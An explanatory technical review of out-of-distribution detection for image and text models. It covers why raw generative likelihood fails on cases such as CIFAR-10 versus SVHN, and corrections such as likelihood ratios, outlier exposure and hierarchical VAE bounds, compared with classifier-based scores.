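# Corrections to generative out-of-distribution detectors and how they compare with discriminative detectors

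## What out-of-distribution detection is and how raw likelihood fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution (ID). Most models have no such check because their designers assume that test data will follow the training distribution. A food classifier given a selfie, for example, still returns the name of a dish. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, uses this example and that of a self-driving system, which should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data.

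Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of data shift. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, for instance in style. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, so every label the classifier can assign is wrong. OOD detection mostly concerns semantic shift. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel built test problems by taking one existing dataset as the ID source and another as the OOD source.

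A generative detector scores an input with a model of the input distribution, usually trained without class labels. A discriminative detector computes its score from a classifier's outputs or internal features. The simplest generative detector flags inputs with low likelihood, which is the probability or probability density that the trained model assigns to an input. This detector can fail badly on images. Since 2018, researchers have proposed many corrections. Here, a correction is any change to the raw likelihood score, or replacement for it, that is meant to make a generative detector work.

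### Datasets, thresholds and metrics

The literature uses a few image datasets repeatedly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dogs, horses and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, also at 32 by 32 pixels. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and FashionMNIST contains items of clothing in the same format. CelebA contains celebrity faces, ImageNet a very large and varied set of photographs, and SUN scenes. When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because its images look much like the training images, and SVHN is far-OOD because house numbers look very different from animals and vehicles.

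Every detector discussed here computes a single score $S(x)$ for an input $x$, where we take a higher score to mean a more ordinary input. The detector accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Practitioners usually set the threshold $\lambda$ from ID data alone, so that 95% of ID inputs pass. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass at this threshold, so lower is better. The other common metric, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input gets a lower score than a random ID input, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector.

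Suppose twenty ID inputs receive the scores 1, 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 23, while four OOD inputs receive 0, 2, 4 and 8.5. A threshold of 5 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, or 95%. It also accepts one of the four OOD inputs, the one that scored 8.5, so FPR95 is 25%. AUROC compares each OOD input with each ID input, which gives 80 pairs. The OOD input at 0 scores below all 20 ID inputs, the inputs at 2 and 4 score below 19 each, and the input at 8.5 scores below 15. In total, 73 of the 80 pairs are correctly ordered, so AUROC is about 0.91.

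An AUROC well under 0.5 means the detector separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order, so it performs worse than random guessing. Hendrycks and Gimpel also caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group is far more common than the other. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare.

### Scores computed from a classifier

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into class probabilities. The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel takes the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

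$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Scoring inputs by the classifier's top probability gave an AUROC of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against SUN. The top probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself, since an MNIST classifier assigned random noise an average top probability of 91%. But detection only requires that OOD inputs tend to score lower than ID inputs, and they did on most of the tasks tested.

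Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it, the energy:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, and low energy marks an input as ID. At $T = 1$, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. ID inputs tend to have lower energy and a larger top logit, so these differences partly cancel in the softmax score. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also argue that energy is aligned with input density, though the link is loose because the ordinary classification loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and doesn't fix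 the overall level of the logits for each input. Both scores remain in use as baselines; *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies them to plant disease classifiers.

Other detectors look one layer further back, at the feature vector $\phi(x)$ from which the classifier computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance, a distance measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction, to the nearest class mean:

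$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

This amounts to fitting a Gaussian to each class in feature space and taking the log-density under the closest one, up to constants. In one sense, the score is therefore a density score, although the features come from a classifier trained on labels. Lee and colleagues improve the score by adding a small perturbation to the input and combining the scores of several layers.

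The Gaussian assumption does not hold in general. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on such features and rejected it for each class. Their own score drops the assumption. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and measure the distance from the test input's vector $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour $z_{(k)}$ among the training vectors:

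$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The value of $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The scaling matters a good deal, since plain nearest-neighbour distance on a standard classifier's features performed poorly.

### Generative models and their likelihoods

A generative model with a tractable likelihood is a function $p(x;\theta)$ that assigns a density to every possible input. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise the average of $\log p(x;\theta)$ over the training data. Since a density must integrate to one, raising it in one region lowers it in others, and it seemed reasonable to expect unfamiliar images to lie in the regions where the density fell.

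Autoregressive models treat an image as a sequence of pixel values and predict each value from the ones before it. The model can compute the image's likelihood exactly as the product of the predicted probabilities, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. PixelCNN is the best-known example for images.

Normalizing flows use an invertible function $f$ to map an image $x$ to a vector $z = f(x)$ of the same size, whose distribution $p_z$ is simple, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of the image:

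$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches or shrinks volume near $x$. Without it, the density would not integrate to one. Flows such as Glow build $f$ from many coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of the vector unchanged and uses it to compute a scaling and a shift for the other half, which makes both the inverse and the determinant quick to compute.

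A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that a short hidden vector $z$, drawn from a simple prior distribution $p(z)$, generates each image through a decoder network $p(x \mid z)$. Computing $p(x)$ would require an integral over all $z$, so a second network, the encoder $q(z \mid x)$, proposes likely values. Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

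The expectation is higher when the model reconstructs the image more accurately. The KL term penalizes the distribution of encodings according to how far it departs from the prior.

Diffusion models add Gaussian noise to the training images in many small steps until only noise remains. A network learns to remove the noise, typically by predicting the noise in an image at a given noise level. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A suitably weighted sum of the network's prediction errors over all noise levels gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, much as in a VAE.

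Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension (BPD), which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values in the image. Lower BPD means higher likelihood. The unit comes from data compression. A model that averages 3 BPD could in principle be used to store images at about 3 bits per pixel value, compared with 8 for an uncompressed image.

### Bishop's case for thresholding density

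Density was used to detect unfamiliar inputs long before these models existed. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of error in trained networks and one reason industry hesitated to rely on such networks. It described a quantitative measure of novelty and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives the associated rule, which accepts points where the density exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, chosen for example so that the accepted region holds 95% of the probability.

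Class probabilities alone cannot show that an input is out of distribution. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class $C$ given the input is $P(C \mid x) = p(x \mid C)\,P(C)/p(x)$. Suppose two classes are equally common and an input is far from both, with density $10^{-30}$ under one and $10^{-40}$ under the other. The classifier should report the first class with near certainty, because only the ratio of the two densities matters. Both densities are tiny, so $p(x)$ is tiny too, but dividing by $p(x)$ removes that information. In *Neural Networks*, Bishop (1995) separated this problem from uncertainty between classes. If the largest class probability falls below a threshold, the classes overlap at that point, and it may be better to pass the case to a human expert. Judging whether a prediction is reliable also requires considering the distribution of the input data, for which Bishop referred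 back to the 1994 paper.

Thresholding the density $p(x)$ implicitly assumes that novel inputs are uniformly distributed, as *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) points out. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the density of novel inputs $p_{\text{novel}}(x)$ were known, the best test at any given false-alarm rate would threshold the ratio $p(x)/p_{\text{novel}}(x)$. This is equivalent to thresholding $p(x)$ alone when $p_{\text{novel}}(x)$ is constant. But a photograph of a house number looks nothing like a draw from a uniform distribution over pixel values, which would look like coloured static.

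### The 2018 experiments

Deep generative models made it possible to try Bishop's rule on images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) did so with three model families in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Their main model was a Glow flow small enough to train on one graphics processor. It scored 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, close to the original Glow's 3.35. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood it assigned to SVHN test images, then trained another on FashionMNIST and tested it the same way on MNIST.

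Both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. The table lists the averages that Nalisnick and colleagues report. The last column gives each average multiplied by the number of values in an image, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for the colour datasets and 28 × 28 = 784 for the greyscale ones.

| Glow trained on | Evaluated on | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 | 10,402 |
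| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey image | 0.589 | 1,809 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 15.773 | 48,455 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 | 6,319 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 | 989 |

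A difference of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits over a whole image, so the density that the CIFAR-10 model assigns to a typical SVHN image is roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density it assigns to a typical CIFAR-10 image. Overfitting is far too small to account for this, since the gap between CIFAR-10's own training and test images is about 240 bits. A few unusual images do not drive the averages either, because histograms showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, the corresponding difference is about 880 bits.

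Raw likelihood can detect some unusual images. Random noise takes far more bits to encode under the CIFAR-10 model than any photograph, so a threshold would catch it easily. But a uniform grey image gets the highest likelihood of all. The model trained on SVHN also assigns SVHN images a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 model does, by about 1,000 bits per image. Training on the right data therefore raises the likelihood, but by much less than the difference between SVHN images and the less likely CIFAR-10 images under either model.

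A Glow trained on CelebA faces also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to its own data. A Glow trained on ImageNet did the same, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and a VAE failed too, both on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and on FashionMNIST against MNIST, so the problem is not limited to flows. Nalisnick and colleagues credit Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang with independently finding the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow in the same year. A softmax classifier handles this pair far better. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

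The failure occurs in only one direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the datasets, the model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, and the model trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST images a lower likelihood than MNIST images. A researcher who tested only those two pairings would have concluded that Bishop's rule works. Any explanation of the failure has to account for this asymmetry.

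### An explanation from means and variances

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for the cause within the flow by plotting the two terms of the change-of-variables formula separately. The Gaussian term $\log p_z(f(x))$ was slightly lower for SVHN, as hoped, but the volume term, the log-determinant, was much higher and outweighed it. To test whether the volume term was the cause, they trained a version of Glow that replaces the scaling in each coupling layer with a shift, which makes the volume term the same for every input. SVHN still received the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN did not have the lower likelihood at any stage.

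They then asked when, in general, a second distribution $q$ gets a higher average log-likelihood than the training distribution $p^*$. They approximated $\log p(x)$ near a central point $x_0$ by a quadratic, and assumed that both distributions have their mean at $x_0$. The linear terms vanish and leave

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

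where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. The matrix of second derivatives describes how the log-density curves around $x_0$. If the density falls away from a peak there, the curvature is negative, and a dataset with less variance than the training data gets the higher average.

For the constant-volume Glow, with diagonal covariance matrices, the expression simplifies enough to put numbers in. Let $\sigma_\psi^2$ be the variance of the Gaussian over $z$, and let $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ be constants that depend only on the model's weights, one for each colour channel. The pixel variances, summed over all positions in the image, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted advantage of SVHN is

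$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right]$$

This quantity is never negative, whatever the weights, because squares cannot be negative. That fits the failure of the five-model ensemble and the steady gap throughout training. Replacing the Gaussian over $z$ with another distribution of the same general shape, such as a Laplace distribution, would not reverse the sign. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Swapping the roles of the two datasets flips the sign, which explains the asymmetry.

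Even a perfectly trained model can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data. For example, a model might learn the exact distribution of 3,072 independent values, each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If it is then tested on values with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the average log-density rises by half the difference in variance. This is 0.375 natural-log units per value, or about 1,660 bits over the whole vector. Later tests of typicality rely on the fact that, in high dimensions, nearly all samples lie well away from the peak of the density.

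ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets with overlapping means. If this account is right, a model trained on ImageNet should also assign higher likelihoods to SVHN and both CIFAR datasets than to ImageNet, with the highest going to SVHN, whose variance is the smallest. Both predictions hold. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the effect of variance more directly by moving the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, which reduced their variance. The likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. The flat grey image in the table is the extreme case of this change.

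Still, the derivation covers fewer cases than the experiments. The quadratic approximation is accurate only near $x_0$, and the final formula applies only to flows with constant volume, which excludes the standard Glow, PixelCNN and the VAE. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) adds that the approximation treats the model's density as a single Gaussian, whereas a dataset such as FashionMNIST has separate clusters for shirts, shoes and bags. A smooth map from one cluster to several must leave some density in the gaps between the clusters, where OOD inputs may lie.

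They tested this by giving the models a distribution over $z$ with two peaks and training them on two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, with each class assigned to its own peak. The negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, which should be high for a working detector, rose from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 for the VAE, so the choice of distribution over $z$ matters. However, their method needs class labels or a clustering step before training, and they used only small subsets of the data because the full datasets would have needed many clusters. Clusters also do not seem to explain the whole problem, because it remained for MNIST when the models had an ordinary single-peaked Gaussian and only one class of clothing to learn, which should have left no gaps to fill.

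## Dividing by the likelihood of a second model

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 compresses SVHN images almost as well as the one trained on SVHN, although CIFAR-10 has no images of house numbers. Most of the compression therefore seems to come from properties the two datasets share. If a second model captured only these shared properties, subtracting its log-likelihood from the first model's would leave the part specific to the training data.

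Subtracting log-likelihoods is the same as dividing likelihoods. The second model takes the place of $p_{\text{novel}}$ in the Neyman–Pearson ratio. Using raw likelihood alone amounts to treating $p_{\text{novel}}$ as constant. The methods differ mainly in where the second model comes from, and therefore in how much they assume about the outliers.

### Cancelling the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied the problem of identifying bacteria from short pieces of DNA. A classifier for this task will be given DNA from bacteria that were still undiscovered when it was trained. Ren and colleagues found that the likelihood of a DNA sequence depended heavily on its GC-content, the percentage of its bases that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, so an unfamiliar sequence can get a high likelihood just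 by having the right proportion. In FashionMNIST images, the share of black pixels correlated with the likelihood at 0.85, so MNIST digits can get a high likelihood because they are mostly black background.

Suppose that each position in an input $x$ belongs either to a background part $x_B$ or to a semantic part $x_S$, which contains the patterns specific to the ID data. If the two parts are independent, then $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. Let $p_\theta$ be a model trained on the ID data and $p_{\theta_0}$ a background model. The log of their ratio splits into two terms:

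$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log \frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first term is close to zero and only the semantic term remains. The method doesn't require identifying which positions are background. For autoregressive models, the background and semantic parts don't need to be independent, because the log-likelihood is already a sum over positions. The background positions only need to have about the same total under both models.

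As an example, two images might have 100 pixels each, with every background pixel taking 0.1 bits to encode under both models. An item of clothing has 50 background pixels and 50 object pixels, and each object pixel takes 4 bits under the main model and 5 under the background model. A digit has 80 background pixels and 20 stroke pixels, and each stroke pixel takes 6 bits under both models. The totals under the main model are 205 bits for the clothing and 128 for the digit, so raw likelihood ranks the digit as more ordinary. Under the background model, the totals are 255 and 128 bits. The log-ratio is therefore 50 bits for the clothing and 0 for the digit, which correctly ranks the clothing as more ordinary. Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern in real images, with log-ratios near zero for MNIST and mostly positive for FashionMNIST.

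Ren and colleagues train the background model on a damaged copy of the ID data, using the same architecture. They replace each position with probability $\mu$, using a random base for DNA and a random one of 256 brightness levels for images. At $\mu = 0.1$, a pattern of ten consecutive bases stays intact only 35% of the time, but a GC-content of 60% falls only to about 59%. The damage therefore removes specific patterns faster than it changes overall statistics. They also tried an $L_2$ penalty on the background model's weights, with strength $\lambda$, to stop it from learning detailed patterns.

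For the cancellation to work, the damage must remove the semantic patterns but leave the background intact. The two models must also assign similar likelihoods to the background of both ID and OOD inputs, although neither is trained on OOD data. Finally, the outliers must differ from the ID data in their semantic part. If they differ only in the background, the ratio removes the information that would have identified them.

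### Results and the choice of perturbation rate

For the DNA benchmark, Ren and colleagues used 10 bacterial classes discovered before 2011 as ID data and 60 classes discovered after 2016 as OOD data. They cut the genomes into sequences of 250 bases and modelled them with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that predicts each base from the ones before it. For images, they used PixelCNN++. The table gives the AUROC of each score. The last column gives their best result from a classifier-based detector that was not trained on perturbed inputs.

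| ID data | OOD data | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Maximum softmax probability | Best classifier-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacteria | Later bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.634 | 0.697 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.734 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.910 | 0.946 |

The likelihood ratio worked well on two tasks where the likelihood alone had failed severely, and it beat the classifiers on two of the three tasks. Averaging over 20 classifiers worked slightly better than the ratio on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2019) asked for the revised paper to include that result.

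The ratio lost its lead on DNA in 2021, when *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* pretrained a transformer on DNA, fine-tuned it on the ID classes and reached 0.775 with the Mahalanobis distance. The ratio also did poorly on close relatives of the known bacteria. It scored 0.535 on *Lelliottia*, one of the nearest OOD classes by genetic distance, while the 20 classifiers scored 0.866.

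Ren and colleagues used OOD data to choose $\mu$ and $\lambda$, but not the OOD data from the final test. They used NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, for the FashionMNIST model, and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model. For DNA, they used 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. The best mutation rate $\mu$ was usually 0.3 for FashionMNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

Ren and colleagues also showed how to choose the settings without real outliers. They replaced 2% of the pixels in FashionMNIST images at random, treated the results as outliers, and chose the settings that detected them best. These settings, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. In their validation results, however, the same settings gave an AUROC of 0.414 on NotMNIST, which is worse than guessing, and the best settings they tried reached only 0.798. The choice of validation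 outliers therefore matters, because a background model that works for digits can fail for letters, although Ren and colleagues conclude that the settings are easy to tune.

The ratio's performance also depends on the kind of generative model. Xiao and colleagues later tested a version built on a VAE, which scored only 0.265 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues also trained a binary classifier to separate ID inputs from perturbed ones. With equal numbers of each, the log-odds of an ideal classifier would be exactly $\log p_{\text{ID}}(x) - \log p_{\text{perturbed}}(x)$, the same quantity that the two generative models estimate. But the classifier scored 0.455 on MNIST and 0.508 on SVHN, where the ratio scored 0.994 and 0.931. Ren and colleagues suggest that features good for detecting perturbations may not generalize to other outliers. A classifier can separate its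 two training sets by detecting isolated wrong pixels, and a clean SVHN photograph of a house number has none. The generative models have to model every pixel, so their ratio can still be informative about inputs from neither set.

### A second model trained on images in general

A damaged copy of the training data is an artificial substitute for the other inputs a detector might receive. Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, instead trained the second model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of 32-by-32 colour images from the web. Both models are Glow models with the same architecture, and the first is trained on the ID data. The score is the difference between their log-likelihoods.

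Schirrmeister and colleagues chose this approach because they had traced the failure of raw likelihood to low-level features, such as edges, textures and smooth areas. Glow models trained on different image datasets gave strongly correlated likelihoods, and likelihoods computed from patches too small to show whole objects tracked those of the full model. The team also compared a version of Glow built from fully connected layers with the usual convolutional one, which applies the same small filters at every position and so favours local patterns. They conclude that raw likelihood fails because natural images share low-level features and convolutional networks are especially prone to learning them. Object shapes contribute too little to the likelihood to change how images rank.

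Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, found similar evidence in another model family. They trained one VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, then gave both the same images. The two models' internal features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in the later ones. They also use this result to explain why the failure occurs in only one direction. A model trained on complex images learns a wide range of low-level features that also suit simpler images, but training on simple images doesn't prepare a model for complex ones.

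Dividing by the second model's likelihood raised AUROC to 0.939 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but gave only 0.668 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD task. This gap would be expected if the division mainly removes the effect of low-level features. The detector must still distinguish the objects in CIFAR-10 from similar ones in CIFAR-100, and the main model may not have learned enough about objects to do that.

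This version needs no perturbation rate, but it assumes that the outliers resemble ordinary web pictures. For an input unlike anything in either training set, both likelihoods may be tiny, and neither model's training determines their ratio. Schirrmeister and colleagues also tried scoring images without a second dataset. Glow processes an image at several scales, and they used only the last scale's contribution to the likelihood, because the earlier scales capture most of the low-level detail. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) said that contrasting with a general background distribution was not new in itself, but called the demonstration convincing.

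The broad collection can also supply training outliers. Schirrmeister and colleagues added a loss that trains the ID model to give these images a low ratio, which improved detection further. With this loss, the two models are trained much like a classifier. The group also trained a plain binary classifier on the same data for comparison.

### Training on known outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, had already proposed training detectors on known outliers. Outlier exposure adds a second term to a model's usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$, computed on an auxiliary dataset $D_{\text{OE}}$ of outliers that does not overlap with the test outliers:

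$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{OE}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(x', x)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. For a classifier, the term rewards equal probabilities for all classes when the input is an outlier. For a density model, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an ID image $x$ with that of an outlier $x'$:

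$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(x', x) = \max\{0,\; N + \text{NLL}(x) - \text{NLL}(x')\}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. The loss falls to zero once the outlier's NLL exceeds that of the ID image by at least one unit per pixel. This directly penalizes the wrong ordering that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it for two epochs with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. The table gives AUROC before and after fine-tuning for five of their eight test sets. Textures contains surface patterns, and Places365 and LSUN contain scenes.

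| OOD data | Likelihood alone | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Places365 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| LSUN | 0.764 | 0.909 |
| Mean of all eight sets | 0.658 | 0.837 |

Scores improved on every photographic test set, but the SVHN score remained well below the 0.939 that Schirrmeister and colleagues later reached by dividing by the likelihood of a model trained on the same broad collection. On CIFAR-100, the two approaches scored nearly the same, at 0.685 and 0.668. The comparison is imperfect because one group used PixelCNN++ and the other used Glow. Still, both approaches did better on SVHN than on CIFAR-100. The lower SVHN score fell short of a perfect score by more than two-fifths of the distance from 0.5, whereas both CIFAR-100 scores fell short by most of that distance.

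The method also works for text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a word-level language model on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and exposed it to Wikipedia articles, which raised its average AUROC from 0.812 to 0.992. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) applied the same kind of margin loss to a normalizing flow for mobile robots, using known anomalies.

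Outlier exposure uses more knowledge of the outliers than Ren's perturbations do, because it requires real examples of inputs that the model should reject. *PANDA* (2020), a paper on anomaly detection with pretrained features, explicitly states the assumption that the auxiliary images are more similar to the anomalies than to the normal data. But the match does not have to be close. In experiments with classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues found that natural photographs helped an SVHN classifier detect emojis. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 images from the 80 million worked almost as well as the larger set. ID images with added Gaussian noise did not teach the classifiers to detect new kinds of outliers, which agrees with the failure of Ren's binary classifier.

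### Two bounds inside one model

Havtorn and colleagues need no second dataset because they get both likelihoods from one hierarchical VAE. It has several layers of hidden variables, $z_1$ to $z_L$. The lowest layer, $z_1$, is the largest and encodes fine detail, while the highest layers are small and represent more abstract features of the image. The encoder normally produces values for every layer, which gives the lower bound $\mathcal{L}$ on $\log p(x)$.

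The second bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, uses the encoder only for the layers above $k$. For the lowest $k$ layers, the model samples details that usually accompany those higher-level values in the training data, then reconstructs the image from them. In a model trained on faces, a man's sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared as more layers were sampled. A digit passed through a model trained on clothing loses even more, because the model fills in details of clothes.

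The score is the gap between the bounds, and a large gap marks an input as OOD:

$$\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{>k} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_{\leq k} \mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k} \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

Each bound equals $\log p(x)$ minus one of these KL terms, so $\log p(x)$ cancels exactly when the bounds are subtracted. The difference is how much the bound drops when typical low-level values replace the encoder's. Ren's background terms cancel only approximately, and only if the two separately trained models assign the background similar likelihoods.

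For a model trained on FashionMNIST, the usual bound was 0.420 bits per dimension on FashionMNIST and 0.317 on MNIST, so the digits again looked more likely. When the model filled in the lowest layer, the bound was 0.476 on FashionMNIST and 0.601 on MNIST. The gap between the two bounds is therefore 0.056 bits per dimension on FashionMNIST and 0.284 on MNIST, or about 44 and 223 bits per image.

AUROC on this pair rose from 0.268 to 0.964, and to 0.984 with a tighter estimate of the first bound. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC reached 0.811 with a four-layer model and 0.891 with a ten-layer model. The 0.891 result is somewhat below those of Ren and of Schirrmeister, but it required only one model trained on one dataset.

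Havtorn and colleagues report each result at the value of $k$ that gave the highest AUROC on that test set. This uses the test outliers to choose a setting, so the results don't quite fit their description of the method as fully unsupervised. The advantage may be small, since there are only a few values of $k$ to choose from. They also propose a rule for practical use, which picks the $k$ at which an input differs most from the ID data, but the main results do not use it. They describe the method as free of assumptions about the outliers too, but acknowledge that the score assumes outliers differ in high-level features and would probably fail if the difference lay in low-level statistics.

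### Fine-tuned and pretrained language models

For text, a broad second model often exists already. Developers commonly take a large language model pretrained on a huge collection of text and fine-tune it on a narrower subject. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the likelihoods of the two versions:

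$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)$$

A legal document should gain likelihood when a model is fine-tuned on legal documents, while a recipe should gain little or lose some. Zhang and colleagues use the pretrained model to stand in for the distribution of outliers. This assumes that outliers are ordinary human language, which is far more specific than assuming that all strings of characters are equally probable.

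Raw likelihood can fail even more severely on text than on images. With newsgroup posts as ID data and short extracts from film reviews as OOD data, its AUROC was 0.008. The likelihood of a text is a product of word probabilities, so shorter texts tend to score higher whatever they are about. The ratio from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters raised AUROC to 1.000. Length may have helped here, because the log-ratio is also a sum over words, so a long newsgroup post can accumulate a larger one. The task was also easy for other methods, since distances between the features of RoBERTa, a much smaller pretrained model, had already reached 1.000.

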